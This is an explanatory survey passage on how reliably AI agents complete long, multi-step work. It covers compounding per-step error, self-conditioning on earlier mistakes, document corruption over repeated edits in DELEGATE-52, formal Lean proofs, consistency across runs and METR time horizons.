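The agent in the earlier example, which had 100 records to handle, has only a 37% chance of completing the job if its accuracy per step is 99%, and a 90% chance if its accuracy is 99.9%. If accuracy per step is p, the success rate falls to s after ln(s) / ln(p) steps. A model with 99% accuracy therefore has an even chance of finishing 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy has an even chance of finishing 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would be hard to detect in a test of single steps, lets the model complete ten times as many steps with the same chance of success.

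The formula also helps to interpret low scores. *LongCoT* is a set of 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each has a short question and an answer that a program can check, but solving it takes tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning. Leading models can do each step in isolation. At the benchmark's release, GPT-5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%. If a typical problem took 100 independent steps, a model with 97.7% accuracy per step would score 9.8%. With 1,000 steps, it would need 99.8% accuracy per step for the same score. A score under 10% can therefore come from a model that rarely gets a step wrong. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, so these scores are a poor guide to current models' abilities.

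The formula can underestimate or overestimate success on real work. A model with 99% accuracy per step reaches 99.9% if it notices and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes. Errors may also cluster. Suppose a model misreads the instructions in one run out of ten, gets every step of that run wrong, and otherwise makes no mistakes. Its average accuracy per step is 90%. By the formula, it would almost never complete 100 steps correctly, but it does so in nine runs out of ten. The formula overestimates success if one mistake makes the next more likely.

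### A running total with mistakes in it

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns many five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn names a word, and the model has to look up its number and add it to a running total. If the first two words are "drive" (12) and "alone" (−30), the correct answers are 12 and then −18.

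The researchers first had seven open models answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns also fell over the course of the runs, which the simple formula doesn't account for.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with an artificial history that contained a chosen share of errors. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, so length alone did not cause their errors. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Wrong earlier totals can't explain the drop by themselves, because the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number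 to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. The simulated stock traders behaved similarly when they took over a record full of bad trades and continued the pattern.

Reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training with rewards may have pushed these models toward correct results rather than likely continuations. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may let the model handle each turn afresh. Deleting old turns helped models without reasoning, but this works only when the latest total is all the model needs. Telling models to recheck the whole history at every turn had mixed results, because the checks filled the context and introduced new mistakes.

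Reasoning also let models add up far more words in a single answer. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add up more than about six without it. With reasoning, GPT-5 handled 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it must have got about 99.99% of the steps right.

How much self-conditioning affects agents in practice is less certain. Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures looked like self-conditioning. But an agent may also repeat a mistake because it misunderstood the task from the start.

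### A ledger with 400 entries

A wrong final answer doesn't show which part of a task went wrong, so Serval (*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, 2026) scored three parts separately. The model receives 400 records, one at a time, each with a code and two numbers. It has to number each record, add the two numbers, and report a duplicate if the code has appeared before. Most of the tests used Qwen3-8B, a small model, with reasoning turned off and 20 runs per condition.

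The model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps, and its sums did not clearly become less accurate, but it got worse at recognizing duplicates. The risk of a first error rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half of the runs to 1.1% in the second. The model missed some repeats of codes from 150 or 300 steps earlier. It also reported new codes as repeats, once in the first half and 39 times in the second.

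Serval then added a block of irrelevant text before each record. The numbering failed in all 20 runs, while the sums were about as accurate as before. A list of the codes already seen, intended to help, reduced duplicate errors but also broke the numbering in every run. This matters for software that inserts reminders or retrieved documents into an agent's context, because text that helps with one part of a job can disrupt another.

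The model seems to have been copying its previous number and adding one. When Serval changed one of its past numbers to be ten too high, the model carried the error forward in all 20 runs. Adding a line with the correct number before each record corrected the numbering within two steps. With that line, irrelevant text caused no failures in 20 runs of 200 steps, compared with 15 failures without it. A single correction was less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, eight returned to the correct numbering for at least five steps, but four of those later went wrong again.

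The reminders came from a program that already knew the right answer, and a real agent may not have such a program. Larger models and reasoning models may also behave differently. Still, the experiment suggests that an agent should frequently get important running values from a reliable outside record.

### Following a chain of rules

Deduction requires a model to carry forward conclusions as well as numbers. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* describes ProloNg, a set of 2,400 questions written in the logic programming language Prolog. Each question supplies facts and rules and asks whether a claim follows from them. For example, a rule might be that a person may sign for a company if the company has appointed them and they are a director. To show that Ana may sign, a solver must establish both conditions, and each may depend on further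 rules.

Depth is the length of the longest chain of rules and runs from 0 to 22. Half the claims at each depth are provable, and for the other half the researchers altered one necessary fact. Guessing therefore gives 50% accuracy.

All eight models did well on shallow questions, but most scored close to chance beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with GPT-5.5 until depth 12, then declined sharply and ended near chance. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate until depth 16 and scored 67% at depth 20. The study did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

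Deeper questions also had longer texts, so the researchers ran a second test on four open models in which questions of every depth used the same texts:

| Depth | Accuracy, text grows with depth | Typical length (tokens) | Accuracy, same texts at every depth | Typical length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 133 | 85.5% | 2,604 |
| 4 | 97.8% | 351 | 77.3% | 2,604 |
| 8 | 84.3% | 1,329 | 74.7% | 2,604 |
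| 10 | 69.8% | 2,543 | 68.3% | 2,604 |

At depth 0, where the model only has to find a stated fact, it scored about 14 points lower with the longer text. Going from depth 0 to depth 10 in the same texts lowered its score by another 17 points. Length and depth both reduced performance, even in texts of a few pages.

The questions are harder than their depth suggests. Rules usually have more than one condition, so a proof branches, and it uses every rule and fact in the text. At depth 22 the text is typically 62,000 tokens long. Most of the models could write no more than 64,000 tokens, which left little room to work through such a proof in full.

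As questions got deeper, several models answered more often that the claim was unprovable. The researchers suggest that the models were in effect giving up. But ordinary slips would produce the same bias, because overlooking one fact is enough to make a provable claim look unprovable, while a slip rarely does the reverse. The summaries of GPT-5.5's reasoning fit this explanation, since they often start correctly and then describe a fact as missing when it is in the text.

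Many correct answers were also reached for the wrong reasons. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly rejected 91 unprovable claims, but its reasoning identified the altered fact in only 11% of them. It also rejected 97 of the 100 provable claims. If a company used such a model to check transactions against its rules, the model could correctly reject a transaction but give a false explanation, and staff might then try to fix the wrong problem.

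### Counting identical letters

In the simplest of these tests, a model must count the letters in a sequence such as "a, a, a, a". Dai and Fan introduced it in May 2026 as Stable Counting Capacity, in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*. Their revised and larger study, *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, defines counting capacity as the length up to which a model gives the exact count most of the time.

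They measured 205 models. Half could count no more than 50 letters, and the highest limit was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89. Models were almost always right up to their limit and almost always wrong soon after it. Small changes in format moved the limit a great deal. One leading model counted to 89 when the letters were separated by commas, but only to 19 when they were separated by section signs.

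Reasoning usually didn't help. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off, and the median change in capacity was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. Their explanation is that a model can write "32 so far" but can't find its place again, because every "a" looks the same. A person would keep their place by making pencil marks on the page. In a different task, where models tracked four objects through a series of swaps, each swap was distinct enough to refer back to, and reasoning raised the median capacity 4.6-fold.

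The May paper concluded that all models "lack open-ended logical generalization", a claim much broader than counting letters can support. The revised paper treats any link to long-running work only as a hypothesis. Its best evidence for that link is that models that count further also tend to complete longer tasks in METR's tests, even after adjustment for general ability. But this result comes from 24 models, and adding counting capacity to a general score did not clearly improve predictions of task length.

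Most work also differs from this counting test. Invoices have numbers and dates, so an agent can record where it stopped. An agent that can run code needs only one line of code to count identical letters. A low counting capacity is therefore weak evidence that an agent would lose its place in a stack of invoices.

### Proofs with tens of thousands of parts

Agents have finished jobs far longer than any of these tests. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents rewrote a simplified version of that proof in Lean, a language in which a program checks every logical step. According to Anthropic, the agents wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, and the final proof contains 29,500 intermediate theorems.

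Without a checker, this would have had almost no chance of succeeding. If each theorem had a 99.9% chance of being correct, the chance that all 29,500 were correct would be less than one in a trillion. Lean prevents errors from accumulating by rejecting a faulty proof before anything else can depend on it. If an agent succeeds on half its attempts and can keep trying, it needs two attempts per theorem on average, or about 59,000 for the whole project. A longer proof needs more attempts but is no less likely to succeed, as long as the agents are capable of proving every theorem. The actual run used about six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 for each theorem proved.

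Even with a checker, the agents in several early attempts had the same trouble as the models in the benchmarks. They lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform built by researchers at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia research group, explains that the platform keeps all the statements in one structure, linked by their proofs, which agents used to see what was already proved and what to attempt next. The platform also stores statements separately from proofs and describes each statement in plain language so that agents can search for it. An agent that needs an earlier theorem can look up its statement without reading the thousands of lines that prove it, so no agent has to hold more than a small part of the project in its context.

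Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports an even larger project, the formalization of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which are mathematical objects that describe symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that the system divided the work into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that the checking also exposed a flaw in a published argument for one of the theorems involved, and that the final proof takes another route.

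People had already done much of the planning for both projects. The agents had published proofs to follow, Axiom gave its agents an initial blueprint, and an Anthropic researcher occasionally told the Claude agents what to prioritise. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do. The projects are therefore evidence about how well agents carry out a long plan, which Sinha and colleagues also tested.

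The benchmark failures are consistent with the finished proofs because the two were produced under different conditions. The benchmarks measure how far a model gets with only its context and its own reasoning, while the proofs show what similar models can do with shared files, small tasks and a program that rejects mistakes. A low score on ProloNg is a reason not to let a model trace a long chain of rules unaided, but it is weak evidence against an agent that can run the same rules in a Prolog interpreter, which solves even the largest of these problems in half a second.

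Files without a checker provide only part of this protection. Serval's model copied a wrong number forward indefinitely, and an agent could do the same with a wrong entry in its notes. Even Lean can't check whether a theorem states what its author intended, so Anthropic used another program to confirm that the final statement matched the one in Lean's main public library. In bookkeeping, the bank's closing balance can expose a wrong total, but an agent that summarises 300 interviews has no such figure to compare its summary with.

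## Editing documents over twenty rounds

When an agent edits the same document many times, each edit starts from the text the last one produced, including any mistakes. The damage is hard to measure because a tester would normally need a correct version of the document after every edit. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, avoided this by having models undo each edit and comparing the restored document with the original. Their test, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields, from accounting and Python code to crystallography and music notation.

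### A ledger split and merged

DELEGATE-52 has 310 work environments. Each contains a real document of about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, several reversible editing tasks, and distractor files, which cover related topics but aren't needed for the tasks. One environment uses the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit, and its distractors include a chart of accounts and the rules for reimbursing expenses.

In one task, the model is instructed to split the ledger into a separate file for each expense category, and then to merge the files into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original ledger. If the model drops a $40 payment during the split, the merge can't restore it, and the payment stays missing in every later task. Other tasks convert the amounts to euros or rewrite the ledger in another accounting format. When an edit would destroy information, such as the original order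 of the entries, the model is instructed to record that information in an extra file.

An edit and its reversal make one round trip, or two interactions. The main experiment chains ten round trips and scores the document after each:

score after k interactions = similarity(original, document after k/2 round trips)

Laban and colleagues wrote a program for each field that extracts the document's contents and compares those, because a character-by-character comparison would penalise harmless changes, such as writing 0.2 kg instead of 200 g. In a recipe, the ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score, and the tips for 20%. If the ingredient list scores 80% and the rest is intact, the recipe scores 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 92%.

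The paper treats a 25-point loss as corruption of 25% of the content, but this is only an approximation. The scoring was designed so that deleting a tenth of a document would lower the score by at least a tenth, but it can fall further. Still, general-purpose measures were worse at catching small but important changes. GPT-5.4's ratings of how well documents had survived correlated at 0.63 with the field-specific scores, and at only 0.47 when the original and edited versions were similar in length. Judges of this kind tended to overrate damaged documents that looked much like the original. Some of the disagreement could come from faults in the field-specific programs, whose scores Laban and colleagues treat as correct.

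### What the models preserved

The table gives results for eight of the 19 models. The third column shows the final score each model would have had if every round trip had preserved the same share as the first. A critical failure is a round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 20, at a constant rate | After 20, measured | Runs with a critical failure |
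|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2% | 44% | 66.0% | 53.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% | 61.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 31% | 49.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 0% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

The average loss was about 25 points for the top three models and 50 points for all 19. A short test would have missed some large differences between models. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two interactions but finished 16 points apart.

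Laban and colleagues call a model ready for delegated work in a field if it scores at least 98% after 20 interactions. At a constant rate, that requires preserving 99.9% per interaction, since 0.999²⁰ = 0.98. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the threshold in 11 of the 52 fields. Python was the only field where most models reached it (17 of 19).

Most fields have only six documents, so one damaged document can put a field below the threshold. A field falls short even if five come back perfect and the sixth loses 13 points. Still, some fields do seem safer than others. If Gemini's critical failures had been spread randomly across documents, only about three fields would have had none, but Gemini passed in 11.

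Text that follows a rigid pattern seems easier for models to edit. In single round trips, GPT-5.2 averaged 97.3% on science and engineering documents and 89.9% on everyday ones such as recipes. It did better on repetitive documents and worse on ordinary prose, but both effects were small. Tasks that involved splitting and merging were also harder, although this explained less than 1% of the variation in scores. Users therefore can't reliably predict from the type of document or task whether an edit will go wrong.

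### Large losses in a few rounds

Every model in the table finished above its constant-rate figure, so later round trips did less damage on average than the first. The models can't have learned from experience, because each step was a fresh session with no record of earlier ones.

One likely reason is that the environments ran out of new tasks. Each has about seven on average, so from around the fourteenth interaction the models were mostly repeating edits. Gemini stayed close to the constant rate until interaction 12, when it scored 83.9% against a predicted 82%, and then lost only three more points.

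Uneven damage also slows the average decline. Suppose half the documents lose 6.4% in every round trip and the other half lose nothing. The average after one round trip is 96.8%, the same as Gemini's. After ten, it is 76%, because half the documents are still perfect. It would be 72% if every document lost 3.2% per round trip.

Critical failures accounted for 86% of Gemini's losses, but 62% of its runs had none, so the damage was uneven. These failures lowered the average score across all runs by 19.2 points, which means the runs that had any must have lost an average of about 50 points to them. Gemini's average of 80.9% therefore combines many documents that survived almost intact with a smaller number that were severely damaged. A user who checked the first few results could easily see only good ones.

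Laban and colleagues also separated missing content from wrong content by counting items such as ingredients or ledger entries. If a list of ten ingredients comes back with eight and the document scores 60%, they attribute 20 of the lost points to deletion and the remaining 20 to corruption. Deletion caused 70–73% of the losses for the weak models GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22–27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The method undercounts deletion when a model drops one item and invents another, since the total stays the same. Even so, a document's length doesn't reliably show whether a strong model has damaged it.

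### Larger files and more varied work

Longer documents degraded more. In tests on one document from each of five fields, cut to different lengths, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% after 20 interactions at about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% at about 10,000. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by roughly 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 after 20. With only five documents at each length, the individual figures are noisy, and after two interactions the 6,000-token versions scored higher than the 1,000-token ones. But noise of that size can't explain the overall decline.

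Removing distractor files raised GPT-5.4's score by only 0.4 points after two interactions but by 6.3 points after 20, from 71.5% to 77.8%. The three older GPT models in this test also scored 3 to 8 points higher without distractors after 20 interactions.

Losses continued in longer runs, though more slowly. After 100 interactions, GPT-5.4 was down to 58.7% and GPT-4.1 to 33.3%. These runs repeated the same small sets of tasks, so they are weak evidence about what would happen over 100 different edits.

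In a separate experiment on 50 documents, GPT-5.4 finished with 87.1% when it repeated one edit and its reversal ten times, but with 66.9% when it worked through all the edits for a document. Laban and colleagues conclude that the variety of tasks is the main cause of the damage.

A simpler explanation is that varied work exposes every document to its most damaging edit. Suppose a document has six possible edits, one of which destroys 30% of it the first time and does no further harm, while the other five are safe. If six copies each go through a different edit ten times, five stay perfect and one falls to 70%, for an average of 95%. If every copy goes through all six edits, they all fall to 70%. Someone who delegates work can therefore infer little about the safety of one kind of edit from a safe record on another.

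### Whether better tools would help

In the main experiment, the models had no tools and had to write out each edited document in full. Laban and colleagues then gave four GPT models a basic harness that let them read, write and delete files and run Python. The models scored about 6 points lower on average with the harness, even though they initially saw only the names of the distractor files and opened only about a fifth of those files. GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3% and GPT-4.1 from 49.5% to 40.4%.

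The harness had no command for changing a single passage, so a model that used the write command had to produce the whole file again. In the Hacker News discussion *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, Simon Willison called this "just round-tripping with an extra step". The objection is strong, because a command that changes one line can't accidentally alter the others, but it doesn't explain the whole result. GPT-5.4 ran code for 45% of its edits and could have used it to make precise replacements. Many of the tasks also require reorganising the entire document, so a command for small replacements would be of limited help.

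In a reply, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Microsoft's research team accepts that the harness does not represent commercial systems. The team describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test rather than a measure of whether users get their work done, and argues that verification and specialised tools can reduce the damage. It gives no DELEGATE-52 scores for a system with these additions.

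Other studies suggest which kinds of software help. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026) describes a system for editing server configuration files in which the model proposes a new value and an ordinary program inserts it, so the rest of the file can't change. The paper acknowledges that leading models usually rewrite whole files faithfully, but the program preserves the rest of the file every time and at a predictable cost. However, about 80 of the 83 test tasks came from a single file, and the system can't yet add new sections. It would work better for correcting one payment in the Hack Club ledger than for the split into categories. For documents more generally, *RevGuard* (2026) proposes software that previews edits, enforces rules about what must stay the same, and can restore an earlier version.

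Editing a file through code carries its own risks. *WordInferBench* (2026), a test of editing Word documents, describes failures caused by the file format. A Word document is a compressed package of files, and some agents unpacked it, changed the contents and repacked it in a way that could break internal references. Word could then reject the document or silently discard the changes. In another case, an agent asked to make a plain scatter chart used the code number for one with connecting lines.

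A tool that works with one model may also work less well with its successor. Willison (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 had more trouble than older Claude models with the edit tool in Pi, a coding harness. The proposed explanation is that Anthropic trained the newer models on Claude Code's edit tools, which are different from Pi's.

### What a round trip can miss

A round trip combines the errors from both directions, so a low score doesn't show whether the model damaged the ledger while splitting it or while merging it. Users rarely ask an agent to undo ten edits in a row, so if most of the damage came from the reversals, the test would exaggerate the harm from ordinary work.

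A model can also get a high score after a bad edit. If it files a payment for pizza under travel, the merge can still return the payment to its place in the ledger, and the score will be perfect even though the travel file was wrong. To check whether models were at least attempting the edits, Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 steps. It classified 93.8% of the steps as full or partial attempts, with partial attempts making up 16.7% of all steps. An incomplete edit is usually easier to reverse, so some scores are probably too high.

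*EditPropBench* (2026) tests edits in one direction. It changes a fact in a scientific manuscript and checks whether the model also corrects the statements that depend on it. For example, if a success rate is changed from 80% to 40%, a later sentence that says the method "usually works" must change too. Even the best system missed about 30% of the hard cases, in which the dependent statement did not repeat the fact directly. In a round trip, a model could fail to correct that sentence and still score 100%, because the sentence would be right again once the edit was reversed.

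Using fresh sessions could have made the damage larger or smaller. A model that could see the original ledger might notice a missing payment, and most offices keep earlier versions of important files. But a longer session would also contain the model's own mistakes, which made further mistakes more likely in the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues. Laban and colleagues expect more damage when users explain what they want gradually over a conversation, but they did not test this. They also did not measure how much content people would lose on the same tasks.

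### Newer models and extra checks

The newest GPT model in the study, GPT-5.4, came out in March 2026. The 19 models tested do not include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or any Gemini 4 model. Scores had been rising quickly, from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, which was released 16 months later. The average loss of 25 points therefore probably overstates the loss for current models, but we can't tell from the trend whether severe failures have become rare enough for a user to stop checking.

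An automatic check can help a weak model but harm a strong one. *When Jev Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested Jev, a component that reviews an agent's output and can send it back for revision. On a set of spreadsheet tasks, Jev raised the success rate of GPT-5.4 mini from 60.0% to 66.4% but lowered that of the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol from 87.9% to 81.1%. The four other models also did worse with Jev.

In one task, GPT-5.4 mini left a formula in a cell that needed a finished value, and the review led it to fix the mistake. In another, GPT-6.1 Sol correctly left some cells blank, but Jev rejected the result. The model then filled the cells with the word "Keep", which made the spreadsheet wrong. A check like this protects a document only if it can tell an intentional blank from missing data, which depends on what the user asked for.

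## How consistent agents are from run to run

An agent can perform as unevenly across repeated runs of a single task as the models in DELEGATE-52 did across documents. It may complete a request in one run and fail it in the next, because one different token early on can lead to a different series of actions.

### Once in eight or eight times in eight

Suppose an agent completes a task with probability p and its attempts are independent. Its chances over k attempts are:

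P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

P(success every time) = pᵏ

If an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding on each run, it is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight runs, but it has only a 43% chance of succeeding all eight times. The at-least-once rate is useful when a user can recognise a good result and discard the rest, as the Lean checker did for the agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem. A company whose customers receive whatever the agent produces needs the every-time rate.

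τ-bench, a 2024 test in which agents handle customer-service requests, introduced the every-time rate for agents. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of business software tasks, uses the same measure over three rounds. In the first round, Claude Opus 5 completed five fewer of the 555 tasks than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, so the designers ran two more rounds.

Both formulas apply to a single task, not to an average over many. Suppose two agents each succeed in half of their attempts. The first has an even chance on every task, so it will succeed three times in a row on 12.5% of them. The second always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest, so it will succeed three times in a row on 50%. A user could learn which tasks to give the second agent, but not the first, because it could fail at any of them.

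### Twelve measures of reliability

Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear reactors look at more than an average success rate. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, adapted their practice to AI agents. They divide reliability into four dimensions and measure these with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1. The table gives one formula for each dimension:

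| Dimension | What it covers | Example of a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs turn out alike | Average of (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on one task |
| Robustness | Whether success survives new wording, data formats or tool faults | Accuracy on reworded requests / accuracy on the originals, up to 1 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | 1 − average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for success or 0 for failure |
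| Safety | How often and how badly the agent breaks rules | 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity |

The consistency score drops sharply when an agent's results vary between runs. An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task scores 1, but one that succeeds in four scores 0.36 and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that states 90% confidence scores 0.99 for predictability if it succeeds and 0.19 if it fails. An agent that breaks a rule in 10% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 0.95 for safety.

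The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. The airline part of τ-bench was cut to 26 tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times. Further runs used five rewordings of each request, a different data format, or tools that failed with a probability of 20%.

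Over 24 months of releases, models became substantially more accurate, but overall reliability rose only moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. All the models often failed tasks that they had solved in another run. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run, but in a different order. They coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently.

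Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success rates, improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, whether an agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Calibration alone isn't enough for a user who has to decide which results to check. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always gives 70% as its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user find the failures.

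The consistency formula gives high scores to consistent failure as well as consistent success. An old model that fails a task five times out of five scores 1, while a new one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. Yet the new model is far better for the user, with a 33% chance of five successes in a row (0.8⁵) instead of none. This could help explain why small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead that large models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. Their metrics are meant to be independent of accuracy, so users may be better off even if consistency scores stay flat. The sensitivity to wording is harder to dismiss, because that metric compares an agent only with itself. It may even understate the problem, since an agent that solved a completely different set of tasks after the rewording would still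 score 1 if the total stayed the same.

### Three attempts at everyday tasks

The every-time rate gives no credit for consistent failure. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) measured this rate for models released as recently as this autumn. They built 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or checking a bill, from patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. The agent typically gets a folder of almost 200 files, some outdated or contradictory. It passes only if it meets all of the task's correctness and safety requirements, usually seven or eight.

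A November preprint covered 53,100 attempts by 12 models. The December version covers 84,600 attempts by 19 models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts per combination. Agents passed 42.9% of single attempts. They passed at least one of three attempts in 59.9% of cases and all three in 26.5%.

The last column of the table divides the every-time rate by the single-attempt rate. This gives the chance that, if a given attempt passed, the other two did too.

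| Model | Passes one attempt | Passes all three | If one passed, the other two did too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 78% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 63% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35.4% | 19.4% | 55% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 45% |

The stronger models were also more consistent. Even so, for 22% of GPT-6 Astra's passing attempts, at least one of the other two attempts at the same task failed.

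Astra passed all three attempts on 48.8% of tasks, none on 24.9%, and one or two on the remaining 26.3%. If it had the same 62.5% chance of success on every task, it would have passed all three only 24% of the time (0.625³), so its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. Only the 26.3% is inconsistency in the strict sense, while the 24.9% looks more like inability. Three attempts can't separate the groups cleanly, though, because an agent with a 90% chance of success on a task will still pass all three 73% of the time.

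The harness, meaning the software around the model, also affected consistency. GPT-6.1 Sol passed all three attempts in 50.0% of cases in Hermes but only 35.0% in Claude Code. A company that changes only the harness should therefore still repeat its tests.

Some of the variation may come from the grading. GPT-6.1 Sol graded 90 of the 100 tasks, and in a sample of individual requirements it rejected 16 of the 202 that human annotators had accepted. If it made such errors randomly at that rate, a flawless answer with eight requirements would pass about 52% of the time, and three flawless answers would all pass about 14% of the time. Astra's 48.8% is well above that 14%, so random grading errors must be much rarer than the sample suggests. The sample deliberately balanced accepted and rejected requirements, so its error rate may not match the rate across the study. The OpenClaw Foundation, which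 co-led the work, makes one of the five harnesses, but its harness came third, so the ranking shows no sign of favouritism.

### How long a task can be

METR expresses an agent's ability as a time horizon, the length of task that the agent can complete with a given probability. Length here means the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff time experts on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, run the agent six times on each, and fit a curve that falls as tasks get longer:

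P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success declines. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% thus shortened the horizon by a factor of 5.5.

Those two figures imply a b of about 0.81. On the same curve, GPT-5 would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The curve is also doubtful for very short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute tasks were almost as hard for the systems as 30-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty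 rose steadily with length.

Even among tasks as long as an agent's 50% horizon, the chance of success can differ from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. GPT-6 Astra's results in ShellBench were split similarly, with a smaller share of failures.

Horizons have grown very fast since then. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR later warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it added much longer tasks for its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish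 a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the ratio between GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons still held, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would mean an 80% horizon of about 7 hours. This is a rough estimate, but METR has found very similar growth at both levels.

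The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that different treatments of the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

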